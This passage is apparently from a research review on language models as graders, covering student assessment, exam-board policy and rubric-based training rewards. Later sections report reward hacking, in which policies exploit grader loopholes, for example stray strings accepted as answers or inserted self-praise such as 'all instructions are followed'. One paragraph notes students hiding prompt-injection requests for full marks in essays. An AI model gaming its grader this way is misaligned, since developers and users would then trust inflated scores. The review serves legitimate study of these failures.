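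Fitting a correction to 1,000 labeled examples per dataset removed most of the calibration error. One method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that converts the old confidence into a new one. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it lowered the ECE from 0.389 to 0.026 and the Brier score from 0.376 to 0.157. However, it often did so by giving every rating nearly the same confidence, close to the model's overall accuracy, so a reviewer couldn't use the new confidence to decide which texts to reread. This uniformity suggests that the model's stated confidence had contained little information about which ratings were wrong.

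Wang and colleagues prefer temperature scaling because it keeps more variety in the confidence values, although its Brier score for the same model was 0.250, worse than Platt scaling's. A correction may also need new labels for each kind of work. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of graders had not tested whether a correction transfers from one task to another.

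### Whether preference training is to blame

Many of these biases resemble the effects of preference training described earlier, such as a tendency toward length and confident wording. To show that the training causes them, researchers would have to compare graders before and after training. Very few have done so, and the available results don't support a simple explanation.

Chen and colleagues compared base and post-trained models as graders, with a panel of three other models as the reference. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B chose its own answers 25.6 percentage points more often than the panel did, while the post-trained version did so only 0.2 points more often. Self-preference therefore exists before post-training, and post-training may even reduce it. But each model graded only answers from models of its own type, base or post-trained, so the difference could come from the answers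 as well as the graders.

In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), a reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was slightly more sensitive to bias than one built on the post-trained version (26.6 compared with 23.3). Both were trained as reward models, so the results don't show how a base model would grade without that training.

A base model can predict, with some accuracy, the scores its answers will get. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Base a few examples and asked it to predict how GPT-5.4 would score its answers. Its predictions were well above chance, though noisy and often overconfident. The study did not test a post-trained version in the same way.

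This is too little evidence to conclude that preference training causes graders' biases, and none of these three studies compares the calibration of a grader's verdicts before and after that training. A proper test would have the base, SFT and preference-trained versions of one model grade the same human-scored work with the same prompt.

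## Grading student answers

A grader looks for different things in different kinds of student work. A short answer of two or three sentences is mostly right or wrong on the facts, so the grader has to recognize a correct idea however it is worded. An essay has no single right version, and its grade depends on argument and organization as well as facts. A worked problem can earn partial credit for a sound method even if the final number is wrong, and a program that fails because of one small mistake may deserve half marks.

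### Automated scoring before language models

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, trace automated essay scoring to Project Essay Grade, a 1966 system that used features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation to predict the score a person would give. Later systems, such as e-rater, used more features and learned from large sets of graded essays. They agreed well with human graders on the kinds of question they had trained on but often did poorly on others. Short-answer grading developed separately. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator, explains that short-answer systems graded content and ignored writing ability, while essay systems usually graded writing ability and ignored content, on pieces of about 300 words. A general language model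 can attempt both essay and short-answer grading without graded examples.

### Measuring agreement with human grades

The usual measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Seuti and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *S-GRADES*, define it as

QWK = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, where w_ij = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here k is the number of possible grades, and O_ij is the number of answers that got grade i from one grader and j from the other. E_ij is the number expected if each grader gave each grade as often as they actually did, but assigned the grades to answers at random. A gap of two grades counts four times as much as a gap of one. As with Cohen's kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

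Many studies instead report a rank correlation, which measures only how closely two graders agree on the order of the work. Suppose a teacher gives five essays 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and a model gives them 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. But the model has moved every grade halfway toward the average, so the best student loses 10 points. The average squared difference between the two sets of grades is 50, compared with 250 if the grades were paired at random, so QWK is 1 − 50/250 = 0.8.

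In general, if a model multiplies each grade's distance from the average by a, then QWK = 2a/(1 + a²), which is 0.8 for a = 0.5. Real graders also disagree about the order and may be too strict or too lenient. Let r be the ordinary correlation between the two sets of grades, s the spread of the model's grades divided by the spread of the teacher's, and d the difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations of the teacher's grades. The average squared difference is then proportional to 1 + s² + d² − 2rs. Random matching removes the correlation and leaves 1 + s² + d², so

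QWK = 2rs / (1 + s² + d²)

The formula shows why a low QWK can have several causes. If a model's scores have the right average and spread but a correlation of only 0.4, its QWK is 0.4, and rescaling the scores can't raise it.

### Psychology assignments at three universities

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, October 2026) reports one of the most thorough tests of model grading on real coursework. The test used 761 psychology assignments from the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham. Academic staff had already marked each one out of 100 as part of a student's degree. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash then marked them without seeing any graded examples.

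The researchers wrote 27 prompts by combining three options for each of three features:

- **Criteria:** no rubric, brief grade boundaries or the university's full rubric.
- **Help with the scale:** none, the usual distribution of marks, or that distribution plus a warning not to bunch marks in the middle.
- **Procedure:** give a mark directly, judge each criterion separately, or choose a degree class first and then a mark within it.

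They used a fifth of the assignments to pick the most accurate prompt for each model, then tested those prompts on the remaining 608. They also combined the three models' marks in several ways. The table shows agreement with the official marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), and the highest rank correlation any single model reached.

| University | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Best average of the three | Highest rank correlation |
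|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.493 | 0.484 | 0.609 | 0.616 | 0.671 |
| Nottingham | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.345 | 0.420 | 0.456 |
| Manchester Met | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.282 | 0.345 | 0.433 |

No model was best everywhere. GPT had the highest QWK of the three at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities.

Human markers also disagree. Corsi and colleagues cite a 1997 study of a British psychology degree in which the correlations between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses and were lower on optional ones. The best model's correlation at Cambridge falls within that range, and the best correlations at the other two universities fall just below it. The comparison is rough because each assignment in the new study had only one official mark. If markers at Manchester Met were less consistent than those at Cambridge, every model would look worse there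 even if it graded equally well.

An average of the three models' marks was off by 8.3 points at Manchester Met and 5.2 at Cambridge. Only about an eighth of this gap came from Manchester Met having more very high and very low marks. The gap was almost as large among assignments that staff had marked in the 60s, where the average error was 5.4 points at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge.

### Marks pulled toward the middle

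All three models gave weak work too many points and strong work too few. On average, their combined marks were 11.6 points too high for assignments that staff had marked below 50 and 11.9 points too low for those that had earned a First (the top degree class, 70 or above). For assignments that staff had marked from 60 to 64, the combined marks were only 1.7 points too low. Each model's marks were less spread out than the human marks, with between 46% and 83% of their spread.

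Some of this pattern would also appear with a second human marker. An essay with a very high mark may have had a generous marker, so another person will tend to give it a lower one. If two markers' grades have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6, a 10-point gap between two essays in one marker's grades will shrink to 6 points on average in the other's. In the models' marks, it shrank to between 2.5 and 3 points, a much larger reduction than that level of human inconsistency would produce.

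The bunching is also hard to fix. Telling the models to avoid it helped none of them. Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks, to correct its strictness, raised its QWK from 0.393 to 0.459 and cut its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. Stretching the corrected marks to match the human spread raised QWK further, to 0.491, but increased the average error to 7.6 points, because stretching enlarges the mistakes along with the real differences. An unsure grader can keep its average error low by giving middling marks, and the researchers may have encouraged this by choosing the prompts with the lowest squared error.

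The QWKs were low mainly because the models and the staff disagreed about which assignments were better, rather than because of bunching. At Manchester Met, the models' average mark had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the official marks. By the formula above, the QWK would have been only about 0.4 even if the average and spread had matched those of the official marks.

### Errors that averaging did not remove

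Averaging the three models' marks was about as accurate as using the best single model at each university, with no statistically significant difference in QWK. Averaging was still useful because a university can't know in advance which model will work best for it.

All three models missed the official mark in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on 18.8%. Repeated runs gave nearly the same marks, so random variation doesn't explain the errors. Even among assignments with the same official mark, the correlations between the models' errors were 0.74 to 0.78.

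Corsi and colleagues conclude that the models share biases, and the bunching supports this. The correlation alone is weaker evidence, because good graders could also produce it. Suppose two essays each got 62, but one deserved more. Three good graders would all mark that essay higher, and the study would count their marks as three matching errors. Researchers would need several independent human marks for each assignment to tell shared bias from shared good judgment. Either way, agreement among the models is poor evidence that they match the official marks, because they agreed most at Manchester Met, where they were least accurate.

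### Sensitivity to style

The researchers also measured 33 properties of each assignment, including vocabulary, sentence complexity, errors and length. Five of them correlated reliably with the human marks, and 20 with the models' average mark. These properties and the university together explained 11% of the variation in human marks, 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks and 39% of the variation in the models' average mark.

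Part of this gap is statistical, because a single person's mark contains more random variation than a model's highly repeatable one, and no property of the text can explain random variation. But the models also apparently gave credit for something the staff did not, since measures of sentence complexity and readability predicted only the models' marks. Both gave higher marks to longer, more information-dense work with richer vocabulary.

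### Code, worked problems and short answers

Programming seems easier to grade because code either works or doesn't. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025) tested 18 models on 6,081 student answers from four years of an introductory programming course. The models first solved each task, then graded the student's answer as correct (1 point), almost correct (0.5 points) or incorrect (0 points).

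The models agreed poorly with teachers. Jukiewicz measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, like QWK, falls when one grader is consistently stricter. The correlation ranged from 0.204 for GPT-4.1 nano to 0.470 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Teachers gave an average of 0.73 points, while the models' averages ranged from 0.29 to 0.61. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most lenient model, which may be why it agreed with teachers more than much stronger models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did.

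The models agreed with one another far more than with the teachers. When Jukiewicz treated the models' majority grade as correct, 12 of the 18 scored above 0.8, although each model's own vote helped form the majority. The teachers may have been too generous, or the models may have penalized faults that didn't matter in a beginners' course. The study can't show which explanation is right without a third opinion, such as careful regrading by other teachers.

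A small astronomy study found much closer agreement between model and human graders. Ting and O'Briain (2025), in *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade four homework assignments by each of ten undergraduates. The assignments combined derivations, code and plots. The models saw the lecturer's solution and the student's earlier answers, so they could avoid deducting points twice for the same mistake. The students' average scores from human graders explained 83% of the variation in their averages from Claude and 63% of the variation in their averages from Gemini.

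Both models graded more strictly than the humans and spread the students' scores out more. A one-point gap between two students' average human grades became a gap of about 1.6 points in Claude's grades and 1.4 in Gemini's. This is the opposite of the bunching in the psychology study. A reference solution and a list of specific errors may make a model more likely to use the whole scale. The human graders in this study were senior undergraduates, and Ting and O'Briain found that Claude often caught real mistakes the graders had missed, such as a wrongly transposed matrix. The exact figures are very uncertain because there were only ten students, and averaging over four assignments hides errors on each one.

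In a broader comparison of essays and short answers, published in March 2026, Seuti and Ray Choudhury tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 14 datasets with six kinds of prompt. The models' average QWK was 0.42 to 0.43 on essays and 0.34 to 0.43 on short answers. Short answers about computer science were the hardest to grade, because many were too brief to show what the student understood. Results on chemistry problems with a structured solution were in the middle of the range or better.

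Their results varied widely across essay datasets. GPT-4o mini reached a QWK of 0.96 on ASAP-AES, a collection from a 2012 competition, but only 0.10 with one prompt on ASAP++, which extends that collection with more detailed scores. Differences in the scales may explain part of this gap. The eight groups of essays in ASAP-AES use scales ranging from 0–3 to 0–60. If the researchers calculated a single QWK over all of them, much of the agreement would come simply from the model using the right scale for each group.

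### What raises or lowers agreement

Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of essay grading from 2022 to August 2025 and found QWKs from 0.00 to 0.97. They did not calculate an average because the studies differed too much in what they reported. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and 55 of the 65 assessed language learning rather than knowledge of a subject. Even a high QWK from these studies is therefore weak evidence of how well a current model would grade a history essay.

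The type of question has a large effect on grading. In a 2024 study that Seuti and Ray Choudhury describe, GPT-4's QWK on science short answers ranged from 0.45 to 0.82 depending on the question. Williamson explains that questions are hardest to grade when students give many different answers, including right ones that nobody predicted.

A detailed rubric doesn't always help. In the psychology study, including the full university rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points and didn't improve any model's accuracy. None of the three selected prompts included it. Research that Jukiewicz reviews found that rubrics written for a specific question worked much better than general ones on varied programming tasks. A question-specific rubric can list the steps that earn points, so the grader doesn't have to decide what counts as, for example, the "good critical analysis" required by a university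 rubric.

The best prompt also depends on the model and the university. Telling the models the usual distribution of marks cut Claude's and Gemini's average errors by about half a point, but made GPT stricter without making it more accurate. Prompts that worked well at one university often did badly at another, although this comparison used small samples, with only 27 assignments from Cambridge.

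Graded examples usually help if they come from the same kind of work. In *S-GRADES*, prompts that combined five examples with general scoring principles gave the best results. On ASAP-AES, it made little difference which five examples from that dataset the researchers picked. On short-answer work, examples from a different short-answer test lowered QWK by 9% to 17%, and essay examples lowered it by 13% to 76%. When Llama graded ASAP-AES with examples from another essay collection, its QWK fell by 96%, perhaps because the examples used a different scale.

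Jukiewicz reviews studies in which fine-tuning a model on locally graded work consistently improved its agreement with human graders, although a strong general model sometimes beat a fine-tuned one. Corsi and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which GPT-4 approached human levels of agreement on short second-language essays only when it saw graded examples, and a conventional scoring system trained on the task still did better. Williamson points out that a model trained on local grades can learn the human markers' biases along with their standards.

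Agreement can also change after a school has tested a model. In one study that Seuti and Ray Choudhury cite, GPT-4's reliability fell from 0.843 to 0.779 over 90 days. A school therefore needs to test a grader on its own students' work and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

### Referring uncertain answers to a teacher

In a referral system, the model's grade is used when its confidence is high, and a teacher grades the rest. The system saves work only if the model's confidence is low on the answers it is likely to misgrade.

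*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model, gpt-oss-20b, on 4,562 answers to school science questions. The model marked each answer right or wrong and agreed with the human label 70.4% of the time. Marking every answer wrong would have matched the human labels 58% of the time, so the model was a fairly weak grader.

The researchers measured the grading model's stated confidence, its token confidence and the agreement among its repeated verdicts. They also grouped answers with similar meanings and looked at the human labels within each group. If people had marked similar answers differently, a new answer like them was probably ambiguous. A statistical model combined these signals with the answer's length to estimate the probability that the student was right.

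Cong and colleagues used human labels for a tenth of the answers to train this hybrid and to correct each of the three original signals. The table shows the results on the remaining answers. The last column gives the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin.

| Confidence signal | Brier score | ECE | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.194 | 0.051 | 0.259 |
| Token confidence | 0.218 | 0.096 | 0.221 |
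| Agreement among repeated verdicts | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.279 |
| Hybrid without answer groups | 0.172 | 0.066 | 0.155 |
| Hybrid with answer groups | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.100 |

Agreement among repeated verdicts had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but it could be far off for some answers. The full hybrid had the best Brier score and the smallest worst-case gap. When the researchers set aside the 40% of answers with the lowest hybrid confidence, accuracy on the rest rose to about 90%.

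Out of 1,000 answers, a teacher would then grade 400, and the model would grade the other 600 and get about 60 wrong. If the teacher made no mistakes, 94% of all the grades would be right. Referring 400 answers to the teacher at random would get only 82% of the grades right.

For the overall accuracy to be 70.4%, the language model must have been right on only about 41% of the answers set aside. Since each verdict was either right or wrong, reversing those verdicts would have made them more accurate. Besides measuring uncertainty, the hybrid had evidently learned from the human labels something about the correct grades that the language model had missed, so some of the benefit came from local training.

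A model's confidence is less useful for grading long work. Corsi and colleagues asked their three models how confident they were in each mark, found the replies uninformative and left them out of the analysis. Examiners could instead check essays that the model marks near a grade boundary, which requires no confidence score, but this works less well when the model bunches its marks together. For example, a model might give 64 to a First-class essay that deserves 76. Because 64 is well within the class below, nobody would check the essay.

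### Fairness and attempts to sway the grader

A grader can agree well with people overall and still treat some students unfairly. Corsi and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 which found that model scores varied with students' gender, race and first language, all of which a model can sometimes infer from the writing. The models' sensitivity to style could be one cause. A student writing in a second language may use simpler sentences and lose marks for them, even though the staff in the psychology study gave no detectable credit for complexity. That study did not compare groups of students, so it shows only a risk of bias.

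A school can look for such a bias by comparing the model's errors for students from different groups whose work got the same human grade. This comparison can't reveal a bias that the human graders share. Even if the model's grades and the human grades have the same distribution within each group, the model could still make more individual mistakes in one group than in another.

Students may also tailor their answers to the grader. Researchers found that older scoring systems could match human marks while rewarding length and sophisticated vocabulary. With a language model, students can try to influence the mark more directly through prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in the essay, such as a request for full marks. A member of the public asked the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) how it protected its automated marking of official exams against prompt injection.

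In the coursework studies above, people assigned the official grades, so students had little reason to manipulate a model. Agreement could fall once students know that a model will grade them, since wordy or flattering writing sometimes changes a model's verdict, as described earlier.

### Feedback and learning

Models usually write much more feedback than busy human graders. In the astronomy course, the human comments were typically two or three words long, such as "missing plot", while the models explained each error and how to fix it. One student had calculated the right values but left out the derivation the question asked for. Claude gave half the credit, explained the missing steps and pointed out that the student had mislabeled two results. Grading one student's homework with Claude cost about 10 cents.

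Detailed feedback can still be wrong. Jukiewicz cites earlier work in which models suggested false corrections to code or "corrected" programs that already worked. A beginner may not notice the error, so a mistake stated confidently in feedback could do more harm than a wrong grade.

None of these grading studies measured whether students learned more. Students in the astronomy course reported relying less on language models as the semester went on, but this was about using chatbots for help rather than about grading, and they earned bonus points for reflecting on that use. Seuti and Ray Choudhury describe a 2025 study in which help from a language model cut the time people spent grading English compositions by 38% without making the grades less reliable.

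### Current use and rules

New Zealand's qualifications authority, NZQA, has used software since 2025 to help mark a national writing test that students usually take in Year 10, according to its *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*. NZQA describes the system as machine learning and natural language processing, terms that also cover older kinds of scoring software. In an earlier trial on 36,000 students' work, the system agreed with human markers 80% of the time, the same rate at which human markers agreed with each other, according to an NZQA official in 1News' *AI exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests* (2025).

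NZQA reported that the system marked more than 55,000 assessments in May 2025 and that results came out three and a half weeks faster. People marked 20,128 students' responses, over 36% of the total. NZQA chose responses near the pass boundary, where the system was less accurate and an error mattered most. It also chose those for which the system had low confidence, for example because the text was very short or repetitive. The people checking the boundary cases could not see the system's score.

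NZQA also commissioned outside reviews. The first, by the educational research organization NZCER (2026), found six outliers among the system's results. NZQA investigated them and added checks that flag unusual texts for possible human marking. NZCER reports that a second review, from August 2026, also compared human and automated scores by gender.

Texas uses a similar arrangement for written answers in its state school tests. A scoring engine grades every answer first, and human scorers then grade at least 25% of them, according to the Texas Education Agency. Their scores help the state monitor the engine. Since December 2025, the agency has automatically rescored longer answers in reading and language arts when a student is within one point of the next performance level.

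Cost was a major reason for the change. State officials estimated that using only human scorers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. When the Dallas school district had thousands of tests rescored, about a third of the scores went up. A district has good reason to pick tests that look likely to gain, so this share isn't the engine's overall error rate. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises the state, told the newspaper that using the engine is nothing like asking ChatGPT for a score.

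England is stricter, and its regulator, Ofqual, told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work (Ofqual, 2024). The rules require human judgment in marking decisions, and Ofqual was concerned about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that the ban also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves for the exam boards' qualifications. Ofqual updated its policy paper in July 2026 but kept its regulatory approach, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

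Exam boards may still use AI to check human marking, which Williamson considers one of its more promising uses. A script could go to a second person if the AI and human marks differed widely. She leaves open how much human involvement would be enough if AI became the main marker. Having people re-mark every script would remove the savings, while checking only the overall statistics could miss serious errors in individual grades.

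The European Union's AI Act permits automated grading but classifies AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks, document how the systems work, test their accuracy and design them so that people can oversee them. Schools that use the systems will have to assign trained staff to oversee them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

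## Using a model's grades as the training reward

A language model's grade is a number, so it can also serve as a reward. This method, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, lets developers train models on medical advice, essays and other work that no program can check, without paying people to compare answers. Grading mistakes do more harm in training than in marking students' work, because the model being trained learns from them. If the grader overrates padded essays, for example, the model learns to pad its writing.

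### From written principles to rubrics

Bai and colleagues (2022) got their harmlessness labels from a model that compared answers using a list of written principles, a method they called Constitutional AI. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace rubric rewards back to this method, although it used the same principles for every prompt.

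OpenAI used model grades more directly for GPT-4. Its instructions to labelers had not always covered unsafe requests, and after RLHF its models sometimes gave criminal advice and sometimes refused harmless questions. An early GPT-4 declined to say where to buy cheap cigarettes, for example. OpenAI therefore added "rule-based reward models", which were GPT-4 itself with a grading prompt. The grader received the policy's answer, a rubric written by people and sometimes the user's prompt. One rubric had it sort answers into four classes:

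- a refusal in the desired style
- an evasive or rambling refusal
- an answer with disallowed content
- a safe answer that doesn't refuse

During training, GPT-4 earned extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe. It responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but the two models also differed in many other ways, so this figure doesn't isolate the graders' effect.

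### A rubric reward, step by step

Newer methods write a separate rubric for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this procedure for medical and science questions:

1. A strong model reads the question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one by importance.
2. The policy writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A grader decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
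4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer met and divides by the total weight.
5. GRPO makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

If w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

One of their questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. The correct answer is ethanol. The example below uses three criteria adapted from their rubric, with their weights for essential (1.0), important (0.7) and optional (0.3) criteria, and four invented answers:

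| Answer | Says ethanol (1.0) | Analyzes chemical properties (0.7) | Adds an example (0.3) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Met | Met | Met | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| B | Met | Met | Not met | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| C | Met | Not met | Met | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| D | Not met | Met | Met | 0.50 | −0.25 |

Answer B earns (1.0 + 0.7) / 2.0 = 0.85. C earns less than the average reward of 0.75, so training makes it less likely even though it is correct. D gets the main point wrong but still earns 0.50, as much as an answer consisting only of the word "ethanol".

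A stricter rule gives a reward of 1 only if the answer meets every criterion. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, compared this rule with partial credit when training Llama 4 Maverick to follow instructions. The model scored 58.1% on their test with the strict rule and 53.6% with partial credit. The test gives no partial credit, which favors the strict rule. Training with partial credit did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation.

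Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score. This worked best overall, but a developer can't see how the grader weighed the criteria.

### Comparisons with ordinary reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared checklists with reward models by training the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with each. They started with 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. For each instruction, small models wrote answers of varying quality, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct used those answers to write a checklist of weighted yes-or-no questions covering the ways an answer could fail.

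The 72-billion-parameter model then scored two of the policy's answers on every checklist item, and a program helped score the items that code could check. DPO trained the policy to prefer the answer with the higher total. In the other versions, a public reward model chose the better answer, or the 72-billion-parameter model gave each answer one overall score without a checklist.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later tested their own method, Rubric-ARM, on the same policy. One 8-billion-parameter model writes a rubric and another uses it to compare two answers. In training, each receives a reward when the verdict matches the label in a preference dataset.

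InFoBench, in the table below, tests open-ended requests with several requirements. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| 72B grader, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
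| 72B grader, checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 | 57.8 | 42.5 |

Training with the checklist improved every score, while training with either reward model made the policy worse at following IFEval's precise constraints. But the policy trained with Skywork scored much higher than the checklist-trained one on AlpacaEval and slightly higher on Arena-Hard, so the paper's title is too broad. Checklists were better for teaching the policy to meet specific requirements, but a good reward model was at least as useful for improving general quality.

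The value of the checklist is clearest in the two rows for the 72B grader, where the checklist and its checking programs added 3.4 to 8.0 points. Similarly, rubric rewards in *AMARIS* (2026) beat single scores from the same grader by 1.2 to 3.9 points, even when the grader saw reference answers, though the rubrics also changed during training.

Rubric-ARM had the best score on three of the four tests, but small differences mean little because Xu and colleagues copied most of the other scores from earlier papers. In the one comparison they ran themselves, using GRPO, a policy trained with Rubric-ARM scored 76.2% on IFEval under strict scoring, compared with 73.6% for a policy trained with RM-R1, a reward model that reasons before it judges. Since Rubric-ARM learned from preference labels, its success supports using rubrics to interpret preference data rather than to replace it.

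He et al. trained a much larger policy, Llama 4 Maverick. Its score rose from 51.4% to 58.1% on AdvancedIF and from 37.4% to 40.3% on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. Its IFEval score, already about 90%, did not change. They did not train a version with an ordinary reward model, so the gains don't show that rubrics work better than one.

Gunjal and colleagues also compared rubrics only with single scores from a grader. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,500 prompts from the medical test HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others:

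| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 23.9% |
| One overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer improved both kinds of reward, and a model given one wrote rubrics about as useful as those written by people. But GPT-4o mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the paper's main tests, so if the policy had learned to exploit that grader's mistakes, its test scores would have risen too.

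Rubric rewards can be combined with rewards from programs that check answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which using programs for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

### How a grader's mistakes reach the policy

In the boric acid example, suppose the grader wrongly marks answer D as meeting the first criterion because it mentions ethanol. D's reward rises to 1.00 and the average to 0.875. The advantages become +0.125 for A and D, −0.025 for B and −0.225 for C. This mistake makes a wrong answer more likely and two correct answers less likely. The policy will then write more answers like D, which gives the grader more chances to repeat the mistake.

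Mahmoud and colleagues measured this effect by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with two graders. Before training, they compared each grader's verdicts with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o mini's verdicts matched the majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B's matched on 92% of the criteria in both fields.

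Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so most of the policy's apparent progress was false by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share did not grow and stayed between 15% and 28%.

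The graders most often gave credit wrongly when an answer met only part of a criterion, did not state the required point, or only discussed the right topic. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both models.

### Which flaws a policy exploits

A policy can exploit a grader's flaw only if it sometimes writes an answer that triggers it. For example, some graders accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a math problem. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the policy wrote each such string by how often the grader accepted it. With 256 answers per training step, a string that the policy writes 2% of the time and the grader accepts 60% of the time earns about 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 =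 3.1 false rewards per step.

Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy in 36 main runs with seven graders. In 12 runs, the policy exploited a flaw in the grader, and each time the first string it exploited was the one with the highest product. The string the grader accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one string by rule, and the policy exploited another.

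Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a rare success counts for more. If the grader accepts one answer out of eight, that answer's advantage is 2.47. If it accepts six, each has an advantage of 0.54. On a hard problem, a wrongly accepted answer may be the only one rewarded in its group, which would give it the larger advantage.

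A more accurate grader was not always safer. One grader had an accuracy of 97.9% on ordinary tests and another had 93.3%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs, but the other in only one. The more accurate grader accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

These runs are better evidence of how exploitation spreads than of how often it starts, because Lyu and colleagues had planted the strings in the policy's fine-tuning data. The original model almost never wrote them, and without the planted strings, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps.

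### Self-praise and length

In early runs, He and colleagues observed exploitation that they had not planted. Llama 4 Maverick added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the grader sometimes treated them as true. These claims are an extreme form of the confident wording that some reward models score more highly.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the damage from such habits. They trained Qwen3-4B with a rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise, certain words or a particular layout. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. The table shows the effect of rewarding self-praise in two of them, one trained on instruction-following and the other on medical questions:

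| Version | IFBench, instruction training | HealthBench, medical training |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric reward only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Rubric reward and self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 36.1 |

In both cases, the policy ended up worse than before training. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the policy trained on instructions scored 10.5 and the one trained without the bonus scored 8.5, so a developer who checked only that test would have picked the worse model. The researchers suggest that the Arena-Hard grader may favor the same habits.

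Features that already appeared slightly more often in good answers became common within about 120 steps, while the two most associated with poor answers took more than 450. This pattern is tentative because there were only six runs. If it holds, length should be especially easy to exploit, because longer answers are often better at first.

### What a rubric leaves out

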